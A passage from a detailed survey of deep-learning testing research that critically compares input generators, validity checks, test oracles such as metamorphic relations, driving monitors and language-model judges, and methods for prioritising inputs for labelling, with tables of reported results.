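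The program alters many images in parallel, which suits modern hardware. In tests on six image classifiers with more than 400 such specifications, Zhang and Sui processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a fuzzer that handles one at a time, and found up to four times as many violations in the same time. Both figures are maximums, but the gap suggests that many of the extra inputs added little.

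Zhang and Sui's fuzzer also puts an input that breaks the rule back in the queue, with ten times the priority of one that only adds coverage. DeepHunter saves failing images without altering them again. Altering an image that already fails will often produce a similar failure, so Zhang and Sui's design probably increases the number of violations faster than the number of distinct faults.

### Generating from a model of the inputs

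Altering pixels keeps the search close to existing images. Other tools change a compact description of an image and then produce a new image from it. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes three such tools.

Sinvad encodes a seed image with an autoencoder, adds a random amount to one of the numbers in the encoding, and decodes the result. It keeps changes that make an error more likely or increase surprise coverage. Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of an image-generating network, which represent large-scale features of the picture. DeepJanus represents digits as curves and moves the points that control them, so it needs no learned model for digits.

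CIT4DNN, which builds on input distribution coverage, also generates images from an autoencoder's numbers, but it selects combinations of those numbers systematically. A tester can therefore request an unusual combination of slant and stroke width without waiting for random changes to produce it.

These methods can produce realistic images of digits that nobody wrote, but they make it harder to know the correct label. Adding faint speckles to an image of a 5 doesn't change which digit it shows, but slightly changing an autoencoder's encoding of the image may turn it into a 6.

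### A fault or an attack?

If FGSM slightly alters an image of a 4 and a digit classifier then labels it a 9, software testers generally treat the error as a sign of a fault, because the image still shows a 4. They want to repair the network, so they ask what else the fault might affect. A set of adversarial examples is a rather narrow test suite for this purpose. Pei and colleagues object that such images covered only 52.3% of neurons in their experiments and that larger changes would require people to check the images.

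Security researchers interpret the image within a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much. The image shows that an attacker who has the network's weights and can adjust every pixel by ε can make the network misread this 4. Such images almost never occur naturally, but that doesn't matter here because the attacker creates them. The attacker must be able to make the change, though, and someone who can only hold a sheet of paper in front of a scanner doesn't control each pixel.

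Riccio and Tonella consider small pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing, because a working camera would rarely produce similar corruption. That is a sensible default, but an adversarial example may still lead a tester to a fault that affects natural inputs. The number of failing images is a poor measure for either purpose, because an attacker needs only one successful change per image and a tester wants to find distinct faults.

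Both interpretations also assume that the correct answer has not changed. If ε is large enough to turn a 4 into something people would read as a 9, a network that answers 9 may be right.

### Are the generated inputs valid?

The autoencoder check that Dola and colleagues ran in 2021 rejected 42% of generated inputs on average. The figure covers eight networks, four for MNIST and four for SVHN, and inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. It conceals large differences:

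- DeepXplore's single-rectangle changes to MNIST digits were more than 90% invalid, but its small dark patches were less than 1% invalid.
- For DLFuzz, the share was 36% to 46% on three of the MNIST networks, below 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN.
- All of DeepConcolic's inputs were invalid.

Dola and colleagues then measured neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage separately for valid and invalid inputs. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid inputs scored at least as high as the valid ones. The 72% figure overstates the problem because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid inputs to compare. Without those comparisons, the figure from the paper's tables is about 60%, including a few ties at zero. The groups also differed in size, which affects coverage. In one comparison of equal-sized groups, 100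 valid inputs from DLFuzz covered 46.2% of a small network's neurons, and 100 invalid ones covered 44.2%. The evidence is enough to conclude that a high score on these four criteria does not indicate that the inputs are valid.

The 42% figure is less reliable. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with another type of model, the replacement rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. Both models measure only how unfamiliar an image is, not whether a person can recognise it.

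Riccio and Tonella therefore asked people to judge whether generated images were valid inputs. They ran five generators, each starting from images of the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and from pictures of pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit dataset, and all but DeepJanus, which could not represent ImageNet photographs, produced 20 for ImageNet. The network under test misclassified every image, assuming the seed's label still applied. Two people classified each image or marked it as not belonging to the task, and 220 people took part in total. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. They also ran the autoencoder check that Dola and colleagues had used.

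The table's last column multiplies the share of images that were valid by the share of valid images that kept their label. The result estimates the share of reported errors that were real.

| Dataset and generator | Valid, by autoencoder | Valid, by people | Label kept, if valid | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST: DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
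| MNIST: Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST: Feature Perturbations | 90% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST: DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN: DeepXplore | 51% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN: DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN: Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN: Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN: DeepJanus | 0% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet: DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
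| ImageNet: DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet: Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet: Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Error counts can therefore be too high for two reasons. Some images have no correct answer, so nothing the network answers could be right. Others have a new correct answer, which the count would treat as an error. For example, Sinvad turned a house number 5 into what people read as a 1, and the count would record an error even if the network also answered 1. Counting errors on SVHN would give DeepXplore and Sinvad 100 each, although roughly 61 of DeepXplore's and 8 of Sinvad's were real.

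These estimates come from one class per dataset and only 20 ImageNet pictures per generator. People disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the SVHN images, which were then discarded. These were probably the hardest to recognise, so the true share of valid images may be lower.

The table also shows how poorly the autoencoder can match human judgment. People agreed on 99 of the MNIST images from DLFuzz and accepted all of them, but the autoencoder rejected 59. It did even worse on DeepXplore's MNIST images, rejecting 65 that people accepted and accepting all 18 that people rejected. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so slight grey noise makes an image unlike those the autoencoder was trained on but doesn't bother a person. On ImageNet, the autoencoder accepted every image, including those that people found meaningless. SelfOracle, a second automatic checker,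 agreed with people on 83% of MNIST images, compared with 67% for the autoencoder, but it also accepted every ImageNet image.

Some of the inputs that Dola and colleagues counted as invalid in 2021 were therefore probably unfamiliar but legible digits, which can be legitimate tests. But DeepXplore also produces images that are actually invalid. Its lighting changes turned some digits almost entirely white or black, partly because nothing limited the total change.

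Rewarding validity during the search produces more inputs that the autoencoder classifies as valid. Dola and colleagues added a term to DeepXplore's objective that rewards images the autoencoder scores as familiar. From 200 seeds per dataset, the new version produced 5.6 times as many valid inputs as the original on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time to find one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same autoencoder guided the search and determined which inputs counted as valid, and it does not check whether an image's correct label has changed.

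Riccio and Tonella suggest generating new images with a learned model, filtering them automatically, and using those that pass as seeds for small pixel changes. This would combine the variety of learned models with small pixel changes, which preserved labels better on MNIST. Someone would still have to label the new seeds, since on SVHN more than nine in ten of Sinvad's valid images no longer showed the digit they started from.

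## How can a tester tell that an output is wrong?

A generator can turn a few hundred seed inputs into thousands of new ones, most of which have no label giving the correct output. Testers can use several substitutes for these labels, but each raises some false alarms and misses some errors, so the number of errors reported depends on which substitute the tester used.

### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates an ordinary oracle with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, a tester can check the answer against the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Nobody can write a similar rule for deciding whether a 784-pixel image shows the digit 4.

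For some networks, even a label is not enough to tell whether an output is wrong. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that the best steering angle for a new scene is generally unknown. Even if a tester knew it, it would be hard to decide in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. They therefore judge the whole car, and count the network as misbehaving if its outputs make the car crash or leave the road. This oracle is precise, but it requires a simulator or a real road.

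The easiest substitute is to keep the seed's label and assume that the alteration did not change the right answer. If a generator has turned a 5 into a 6, this oracle raises a false alarm when the network answers 6 and misses the error when the network answers 5. Riccio and Tonella's experiments with human judges showed that the assumption is fairly safe for small pixel changes to MNIST digits and very unsafe for some images generated by learned models.

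The surveys give little basis for comparing how much research attention oracles and coverage have received. Riccio and colleagues counted papers on both and found almost the same number on each. Zhang and colleagues write that much of the literature is about ways around the oracle problem, but their statistics cannot confirm this because they group papers by the property tested and the type of learning. Mughal and Bilal review 83 studies of language models used as oracles for ordinary software, and exclude studies that test language models themselves.

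### Comparing several networks

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree, and treats a disagreement as a sign of error. DeepXplore uses this oracle. Differential testing also works well on the code of learning algorithms. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that found 16 faults by comparing seven implementations of one simple classifier, and 13 by comparing 19 implementations of another. Implementations of the same classifier are meant to carry out the same calculation, but separately trained networks are not, so they can disagree even when the code has no mistakes.

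If networks disagree about the label of an image that has exactly one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, so the network that the tester cares about may be right. For steering angles, two networks can give different outputs that are both acceptable.

Differential testing misses errors that the networks share. Suppose two digit classifiers each mispredict 100 of 10,000 images. If their errors were independent, both would mispredict only about one of the same images, and comparing their outputs would expose nearly all the errors. But networks trained on similar data could easily give the same wrong digit for 60 images, and the comparison would then expose only 40 of each network's 100 errors.

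*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has stated a direct relationship between the models. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that comparing models may become less useful as they improve. Confidence may not help to find shared errors. In a small exploratory test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different providers were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

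Shared errors harm majority voting more than they harm error detection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so for at least 83% of the best model's errors, another model gave the correct answer. A tester could have found most of these errors by checking where other models disagreed with the best one, although weaker models' mistakes would have raised many false alarms. The tester could not have relied on the majority vote to correct the errors.

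### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, any correct program for the sine function must give the same result for *x* and π − *x*, so a tester can run both and compare them without knowing either value. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the method to driving networks, writes a metamorphic relation in the general form

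*p*(change to the input of *x*) = change to the output of *p*(*x*)

where *p* is the program. For a digit classifier, shifting the image by two pixels should leave the output unchanged. For a steering network, mirroring a picture of an empty road should reverse the angle.

Testers can also use relations to test the training program. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of relations for image classifiers that detected 71% of planted bugs. The set includes changes to the order of the training examples.

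If the relation holds for an input, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. A false alarm occurs when the relation does not hold, for instance because the shift pushed part of the digit out of the picture. The method misses consistent errors. A network that classifies a 4 as a 9 in both the original and the shifted copy passes the test, and a network that outputs 9 for every image satisfies every relation that requires an unchanged output.

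### Rain, fog and steering angles

The best-known example is *DeepTest*. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three steering networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had done well in a public competition. They altered road photographs with simple changes such as blur, brightness and small rotations, added artificial rain and fog, and used neuron coverage to guide a search for combinations of changes. The steering angle should barely change under any of these. But a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so requiring identical outputs would cause many false alarms. They therefore accept an output if

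(human driver's angle − angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs, and the tester chooses λ. A larger λ tolerates larger errors.

This rule compares the output with a human label for the original photograph, not with the network's own output for that photograph. It is therefore closer to keeping the seed's label than to pure metamorphic testing, and it works only for seeds that have labels.

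The tolerance is also wide. Tian and colleagues scale angles so that 25 degrees, the maximum, counts as 1. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.3. That is an error of about 0.55, or 14 degrees. The tolerance is larger for less accurate networks. Epoch's MSE was 0.10, so the same λ allows an error of almost 18 degrees.

The table shows how many errors the tool reported across the three networks at different values of λ.

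| λ | Error allowed if MSE is 0.06 | Simple changes | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 degrees | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 9 degrees | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 14 degrees | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 19 degrees | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

At λ = 5, the total is 6,339 reports. Tian and colleagues inspected them by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share was 8% for simple changes and below 1% for fog. They did not publish a similar check of the outputs that the tolerance let through, so the low false-alarm rate is little guide to how many errors the rule missed. Raising λ from 2 to 5 removes 95% of the reports for simple changes, and some of the removed reports were probably real errors, since steering 10 degrees off course can be dangerous on a fast road.

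Tian and colleagues also filtered out simple changes, such as rotation by a certain angle, that moved the network's average error too far from its level on the original photographs. This makes sense for large rotations, which can alter the correct steering angle. But a network that handles a harmless change badly on most photographs will also have a high average error, so the filter can hide the most systematic errors.

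The total of 6,339 counts reports, not distinct faults. Rambo's outputs in fog account for 4,112 of them, and these could all have a single cause.

### Run-time monitors

Once a car is on the road, it has no labelled seed to compare with. A run-time monitor watches the inputs during use and treats unusual ones as a warning, much as surprise adequacy does in testing. SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco and colleagues describe, works as follows:

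1. An autoencoder learns to rebuild camera images from normal driving.
2. The program measures how much each rebuilt image differs from the original, and fits a probability curve to these differences.
3. From the curve, it sets a threshold that normal images should exceed only rarely, for example 5% of the time.
4. On the road, it averages the differences over several recent frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

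The monitor never examines the steering angle. It predicts trouble from the unfamiliarity of the scene alone.

The evaluation used 72 simulations, with three driving networks on three tracks in normal conditions and in seven altered ones, such as night, snow, or darkness with rain. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the autoencoder that caught the most cases at the 5% setting:

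| | Threshold set for 5% false alarms | Threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and road departures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in altered conditions, as a share of safe windows | 12% | 5% |
| Alarms that were correct in altered conditions | 28% | 32% |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results table gives 4.6% for the looser threshold. With windows of about three seconds, 4.6% is roughly one false alarm a minute, which few drivers would put up with. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 20 to 25 minutes but misses 44% of the crashes and departures. SelfOracle still did much better than a monitor based on *DeepRoad*, which predicted 33% of them at the looser threshold.

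Predictions made six seconds before a crash were almost as good as those made closer to it. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result, because conditions on their tracks worsened gradually by design. The monitor may have been detecting bad weather in general rather than signs of the particular crash that followed.

A monitor of this kind has no connection to the driving network, so it gives a false alarm when a scene is unfamiliar but the network handles it correctly, and it misses errors in scenes that look ordinary. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this lack of connection the main criticism of SelfOracle. An alternative called ThirdEye uses heatmaps from inside the network, but computing them while the car is moving takes considerable time.

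### When many answers are acceptable

Unlike a digit classifier, a model that summarizes text or generates images can produce many acceptable outputs for the same input. Comparing its output with a stored answer would reject most of them. Metamorphic testing doesn't need a stored answer, but the tester still has to decide whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to three language models, in about 560,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral", then "entailment" after the program paraphrased the text. The two answers cannot both be right, so the test exposed an error without a labelled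 correct answer.

The models violated the relations in 18% of the tests on average, ranging from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The source data had labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two oracles:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relations flagged just over a quarter of these errors. Usually the model was wrong in the same way on both the original and the altered input. But the 11% in the lower left includes errors on the altered input that the original label could not have revealed.

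The violations also include false alarms. The three researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was that the program changed the text too much or too little. For example, a relation about spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a human reader might not recognize either. Other false alarms came from the second model used to measure how similar the outputs were in meaning. It could treat "singer" and "author" as a contradiction even when both correctly describe David Bowie's relation to "Space Oddity". The sample contained equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is not an estimate for all violations.

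Even a real violation may be hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failing test in ordinary software leads to a place in the code, while the cause of a language model's error may lie in billions of parameters.

### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a language model whether the output is acceptable. The model can assess free text and doesn't need a stored answer for comparison. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that language models used this way are a viable alternative to human evaluation for basic quality and security checks.

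Mughal and Bilal argue that trust in a judge should depend on what it bases its verdict on. If the judge was given the leap-year rule, a tester can check the verdict against that rule, but if it relied on what it learned in training, a tester who doubts the verdict has nothing to consult. This argument is conceptual, and they did not test it by measuring error rates. In just over half of the studies they reviewed, the judge reaches a verdict without any specification. They also found that researchers evaluate judges mostly by how closely they resemble a known oracle, and less often by whether they catch planted faults.

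Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured 21 judges on three benchmarks in which the judge chooses between two answers. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. But two judges who guess will also agree sometimes, so Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

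Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On MT-Bench, the judges scored only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but 85% agreement would then still give a kappa of about 0.77. A more likely explanation is that the 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. The scores may therefore be low partly because the judges are poor at recognising ties.

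JudgeBench is more relevant to testing because its labels record which answer is objectively correct. Kappa on this benchmark ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Results on one benchmark are also a poor guide to another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench. The tests ran in March and April 2026 with the models' built-in reasoning switched off, so newer models, or the same ones with reasoning, may do better. The tests covered only English text, not images.

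A judge can give the same answer each time a question is repeated and still be unreliable. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.99 out of 1, but the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so with an unbiased judge each position would have won 50% of the time. Swapping the two answers is a metamorphic test, with the judge as the program under test. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), an open-source library, automates similar tests, such as rewording an answer or changing its format to see whether the grade changes.

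Panels of judges suffer from the same shared errors as differential testing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

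All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these. They were wrong on the other 29, and comparing their answers could not have exposed these errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the 29 may be debatable. Still, nine judges this accurate would almost never all be wrong on the same item if their errors were independent.

Norman and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels on at least two benchmarks before using it. They also recommend swapping positions and repeating the questions. A judge can reduce the number of outputs people have to label, but the tester still needs human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong.

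## Which inputs should people label first?

Relations, monitors and judge models all miss some errors, so testers still need people to label inputs. Testers usually have far more inputs than people can label. Most methods for choosing which ones to label run the network on every unlabelled input and use its outputs or activations to predict which answers are likely to be wrong.

### What the labels are for

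Labels can cost much more than computing time. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) studied a Hyundai network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class, such as lane or vehicle. To label an image, a person must colour in each object. Google's labelling service charged about $0.87 per coloured segment at the time, and the images typically had five to ten segments. If three people label each segment to guard against mistakes, an image costs $13 to $26, and a second of video, with 24 images, costs roughly $300 to $600. By contrast, *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) ranked 10,000 unlabelled digit images in less than half a second.

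Testers may want labels for different purposes:

- to find mispredictions, for which they rank inputs so that likely errors come first;
- to retrain the network, for which they want the inputs that will improve it most;
- to estimate the network's accuracy, for which they want a small set that represents all the inputs.

The best inputs for finding errors can be useless for estimating accuracy. If a tester labels the 100 images the network is least sure about and finds 60 errors, it doesn't follow that the network is only 40% accurate overall, because those images were chosen for being doubtful.

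A ranking is more flexible than a fixed selection for finding mispredictions. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out that a selection discards the remaining inputs, while a ranking can be cut off at any point to produce a selection. People can therefore label inputs in ranked order until the money runs out.

### DeepGini and simpler scores

A classifier's scores can be converted into probabilities that add up to 1. DeepGini, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, ranks inputs by how evenly the network spreads these probabilities over the classes:

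DeepGini(*x*) = 1 − (sum of the squared class probabilities for *x*)

If the network gives an input the class probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), their squares add up to 0.815, so the score is 1 − 0.815 = 0.185. For an input with probabilities (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the squares add up to 0.345 and the score is 0.655, so people should label this input first. The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random with these probabilities would differ. It is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely.

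Other uncertainty scores use the same probabilities. One is 1 minus the highest probability. Another is 1 minus the gap between the two highest, so the score is high when the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities.

| Class probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability | 1 − gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
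| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores differ on whether the second or third input should come first. With only two classes, the scores always give the same ranking, because each depends only on how far the higher probability is above one half.

None of these scores needs the training data or the activations inside the network. But they don't work for a network that outputs only a number, such as a steering angle.

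### Scoring a ranking

Researchers usually score a ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For *n* inputs, of which the network mispredicts *k*,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the mispredictions) / (*k* × *n*) + 1 / (2*n*)

Suppose a model mispredicts two of ten inputs. If the ranking puts those two in positions 1 and 3, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they are in positions 8 and 10, APFD is 0.15. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

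The best possible score is 1 − *k*/(2*n*), which is 0.9 in this example. It falls as the network makes more errors, because they can't all be ranked first. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the best possible ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

As researchers use it here, APFD (average percentage of faults detected) counts mispredictions rather than faults, so many errors with a single cause can dominate the score. It also depends on the order of the whole list, although a tester may only be able to label the top 1%.

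### Ranking by coverage

Testers can rank inputs by coverage in two ways. The total method orders inputs by how many targets each one covers, from most to fewest. The additional method repeatedly picks the input that covers the most targets not covered by earlier picks.

Suppose input A activates neurons 1 to 4, B activates neurons 1 to 3, and C activates neurons 5 and 6. The total method orders them A, B, C. The additional method orders them A, C, B, because B activates no neurons that A doesn't.

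Both methods have problems when applied to neural networks. Under top-*k* coverage, every input covers essentially the same number of neurons, so the total method can't rank them. The additional method soon runs out of targets. When Feng and colleagues tested LeNet-5, 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were enough to reach the maximum neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, so the other 9,978 could not increase it. *k*-multisection coverage has many more targets, but ranking the images with 1,000 sections per neuron took more than nine hours.

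### Uncertainty against coverage

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with seven kinds of coverage, including surprise coverage, on eight image classifiers. For LeNet-5 on the ordinary MNIST test set, DeepGini had a rescaled APFD of 0.984. Both forms of surprise coverage scored 0.658, *k*-multisection coverage scored 0.599, and neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 scored about 0.38.

Top-*k* coverage scored only 0.023, but this is probably misleading. Coverage reached its maximum after at most 86 images, and the criterion can't distinguish between the rest. A random order of the remaining images would have scored about 0.5, so the low score must mostly come from how the program handled ties.

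*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty, surprise and coverage on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five network designs. The 2021 journal version reports a correlation of about 0.3 between uncertainty scores and mispredictions on ordinary images. The correlation was about a third as strong for surprise, and weak or absent for coverage. The highest class probability, one of the simplest scores, was among the best.

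The correlation of 0.3 that Ma and colleagues found is closer to the maximum than it looks. They used Kendall's correlation, which in its usual form can't reach 1 when one of the variables is only "right" or "wrong". If a network is wrong on 10% of the inputs, even a perfect ranking scores about 0.42. When they added adversarial images, the correlation rose to about 0.6. Much of this rise would have happened even if the ranking had been no better, because the maximum is about 0.7 when half the answers are wrong.

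Testing on adversarial images can also make uncertainty scores look better than they are. In the 2019 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues tested the scores on images altered by an attack, some of which the network still classified correctly. None of the scores separated the misclassified images from the correctly classified ones well, because the scores were partly detecting the attack's noise rather than the errors it caused.

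In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison between DeepGini and coverage with new code and a fairer design. They argue that many attacks stop as soon as the network slightly favours a wrong class, which leaves the probabilities close together and makes the image easy for DeepGini to find. So they replaced the adversarial images with images corrupted by, for example, blur or noise. They compared 39 ranking methods on three image datasets and on IMDb film reviews, classified as positive or negative, and trained 100 networks for each dataset. The table shows some of the average APFD scores, without rescaling.

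| Test set | Neuron coverage (additional) | Distance surprise | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43.8% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MNIST with corrupted images | 48.7% | 69.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42.5% | 76.7% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 45.8% | 71.5% | 72.4% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 61.2% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 46.7% | 57.9% | 68.9% | 68.8% |
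| IMDb | 26.6% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| IMDb with corrupted text | 30.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% | 68.9% |

Neuron coverage did worse than a random order on all eight test sets. DeepGini clearly beat neuron coverage but did not differ significantly from the simpler score. DeepGini's 70.9% on CIFAR-10 is better than it looks, because the networks were only about 69% accurate, which limited the best possible score to about 85%.

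Distance surprise did well in this table because Weiss and Tonella ranked inputs by the surprise value itself, from most to least surprising. Surprise coverage instead puts each input into one bucket, so the total method can't rank them, and the additional method is designed to pick unsurprising inputs as well as surprising ones. On ordinary MNIST images, surprise coverage scored only about 65%. Sampling every level of surprise may make a test suite more varied, but it is a poor way to find errors quickly.

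### A study in which surprise came first

More recent evidence favours choosing inputs by surprise. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing inputs, using 13 networks for images, film reviews, Android apps and steering. They chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs at a time, an average of 125. The table shows how many of these inputs the network mispredicted.

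| Task and network | Random choice | DeepGini | Distance surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 6.8 | 68.8 | 45.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 4.5 | 62.3 | 78.5 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 |
| IMDb, linear classifier | 21.3 | 68.5 | 123.0 |
| Android malware, DeepDrebin | 0.3 | 36.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 22 classification settings | 15.6 | 59.1 | 105.1 |

Several differences in design could help explain why DeepGini won in the earlier studies and lost here. Zhang and colleagues, like Weiss and Tonella, used the surprise value rather than surprise coverage, so their result doesn't contradict the poor scores that Feng and colleagues found for surprise coverage. Zhang and colleagues also looked only at the top of the ranking, while APFD covers the whole list.

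The number of classes matters too. In 15 of the 22 settings, the network chooses between two classes. An input at the top of DeepGini's list then has a probability close to 0.5 for each class, and if those probabilities are accurate, the network is wrong on only about half of such inputs. On the four networks tested with ordinary IMDb reviews, 48% to 55% of DeepGini's choices were errors. Ranking by uncertainty can still give a good APFD, because the errors come early, even if mixed with correct answers.

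These differences don't fully explain the IMDb result. On the same four networks, 93% to 99% of the reviews chosen by distance surprise were errors. With only two classes, a developer could reverse the network's answers on those reviews and be right almost every time. Either the activations contain a lot of information that the network fails to use, or something in the experiment favoured distance surprise. For example, the calculation may have used the correct class of each review, which a tester would not know before labelling it. The IMDb result needs replication before testers rely on it, especially since Weiss and Tonella found that distance surprise did worse than DeepGini on IMDb.

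Finding more mispredictions also didn't always mean finding more faults. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar mispredictions into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. For the linear classifier on IMDb, distance surprise found 123 mispredictions that fell into 2 clusters, while random choice found 21 that fell into 4.

Coverage did better on steering, where DeepGini and distance surprise don't apply. Inputs chosen by neuron coverage included 66 errors on average, compared with 38 for inputs chosen at random. These counts average over error thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees, so they include some very small deviations. Still, coverage can be useful for ranking inputs when a network doesn't output class probabilities.

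### Labelling road images at Hyundai

Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise could reduce labelling costs in industry. If a network does well on unsurprising images, developers can assume it will keep doing so and leave those images unlabelled. Likelihood surprise is slow to compute when there are many training traces, so the team replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a trace lies from the average training trace, relative to how much the training traces vary. For a single neuron with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 3 gives a surprise of 2. With multiple neurons, the formula also accounts for correlations between them.

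The first batch of data had 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images, all from cameras on a moving vehicle. Kim and colleagues found that surprise correlated with the network's performance, and they report cutting labelling costs by up to 50% with negligible inaccuracy in the evaluation. At the public prices they quote, labelling the test images would cost about $28,000 to $57,000, so halving this would save about $14,000 to $28,000. Developers can also accept smaller savings for a more accurate evaluation.

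This is stronger evidence of practical value than another result on MNIST would be, but it comes from one company and one task. The saving also depends on the network continuing to do well on unsurprising images. If the network starts to make errors on familiar-looking roads, developers who don't label those images won't notice.

### Retraining and estimating accuracy

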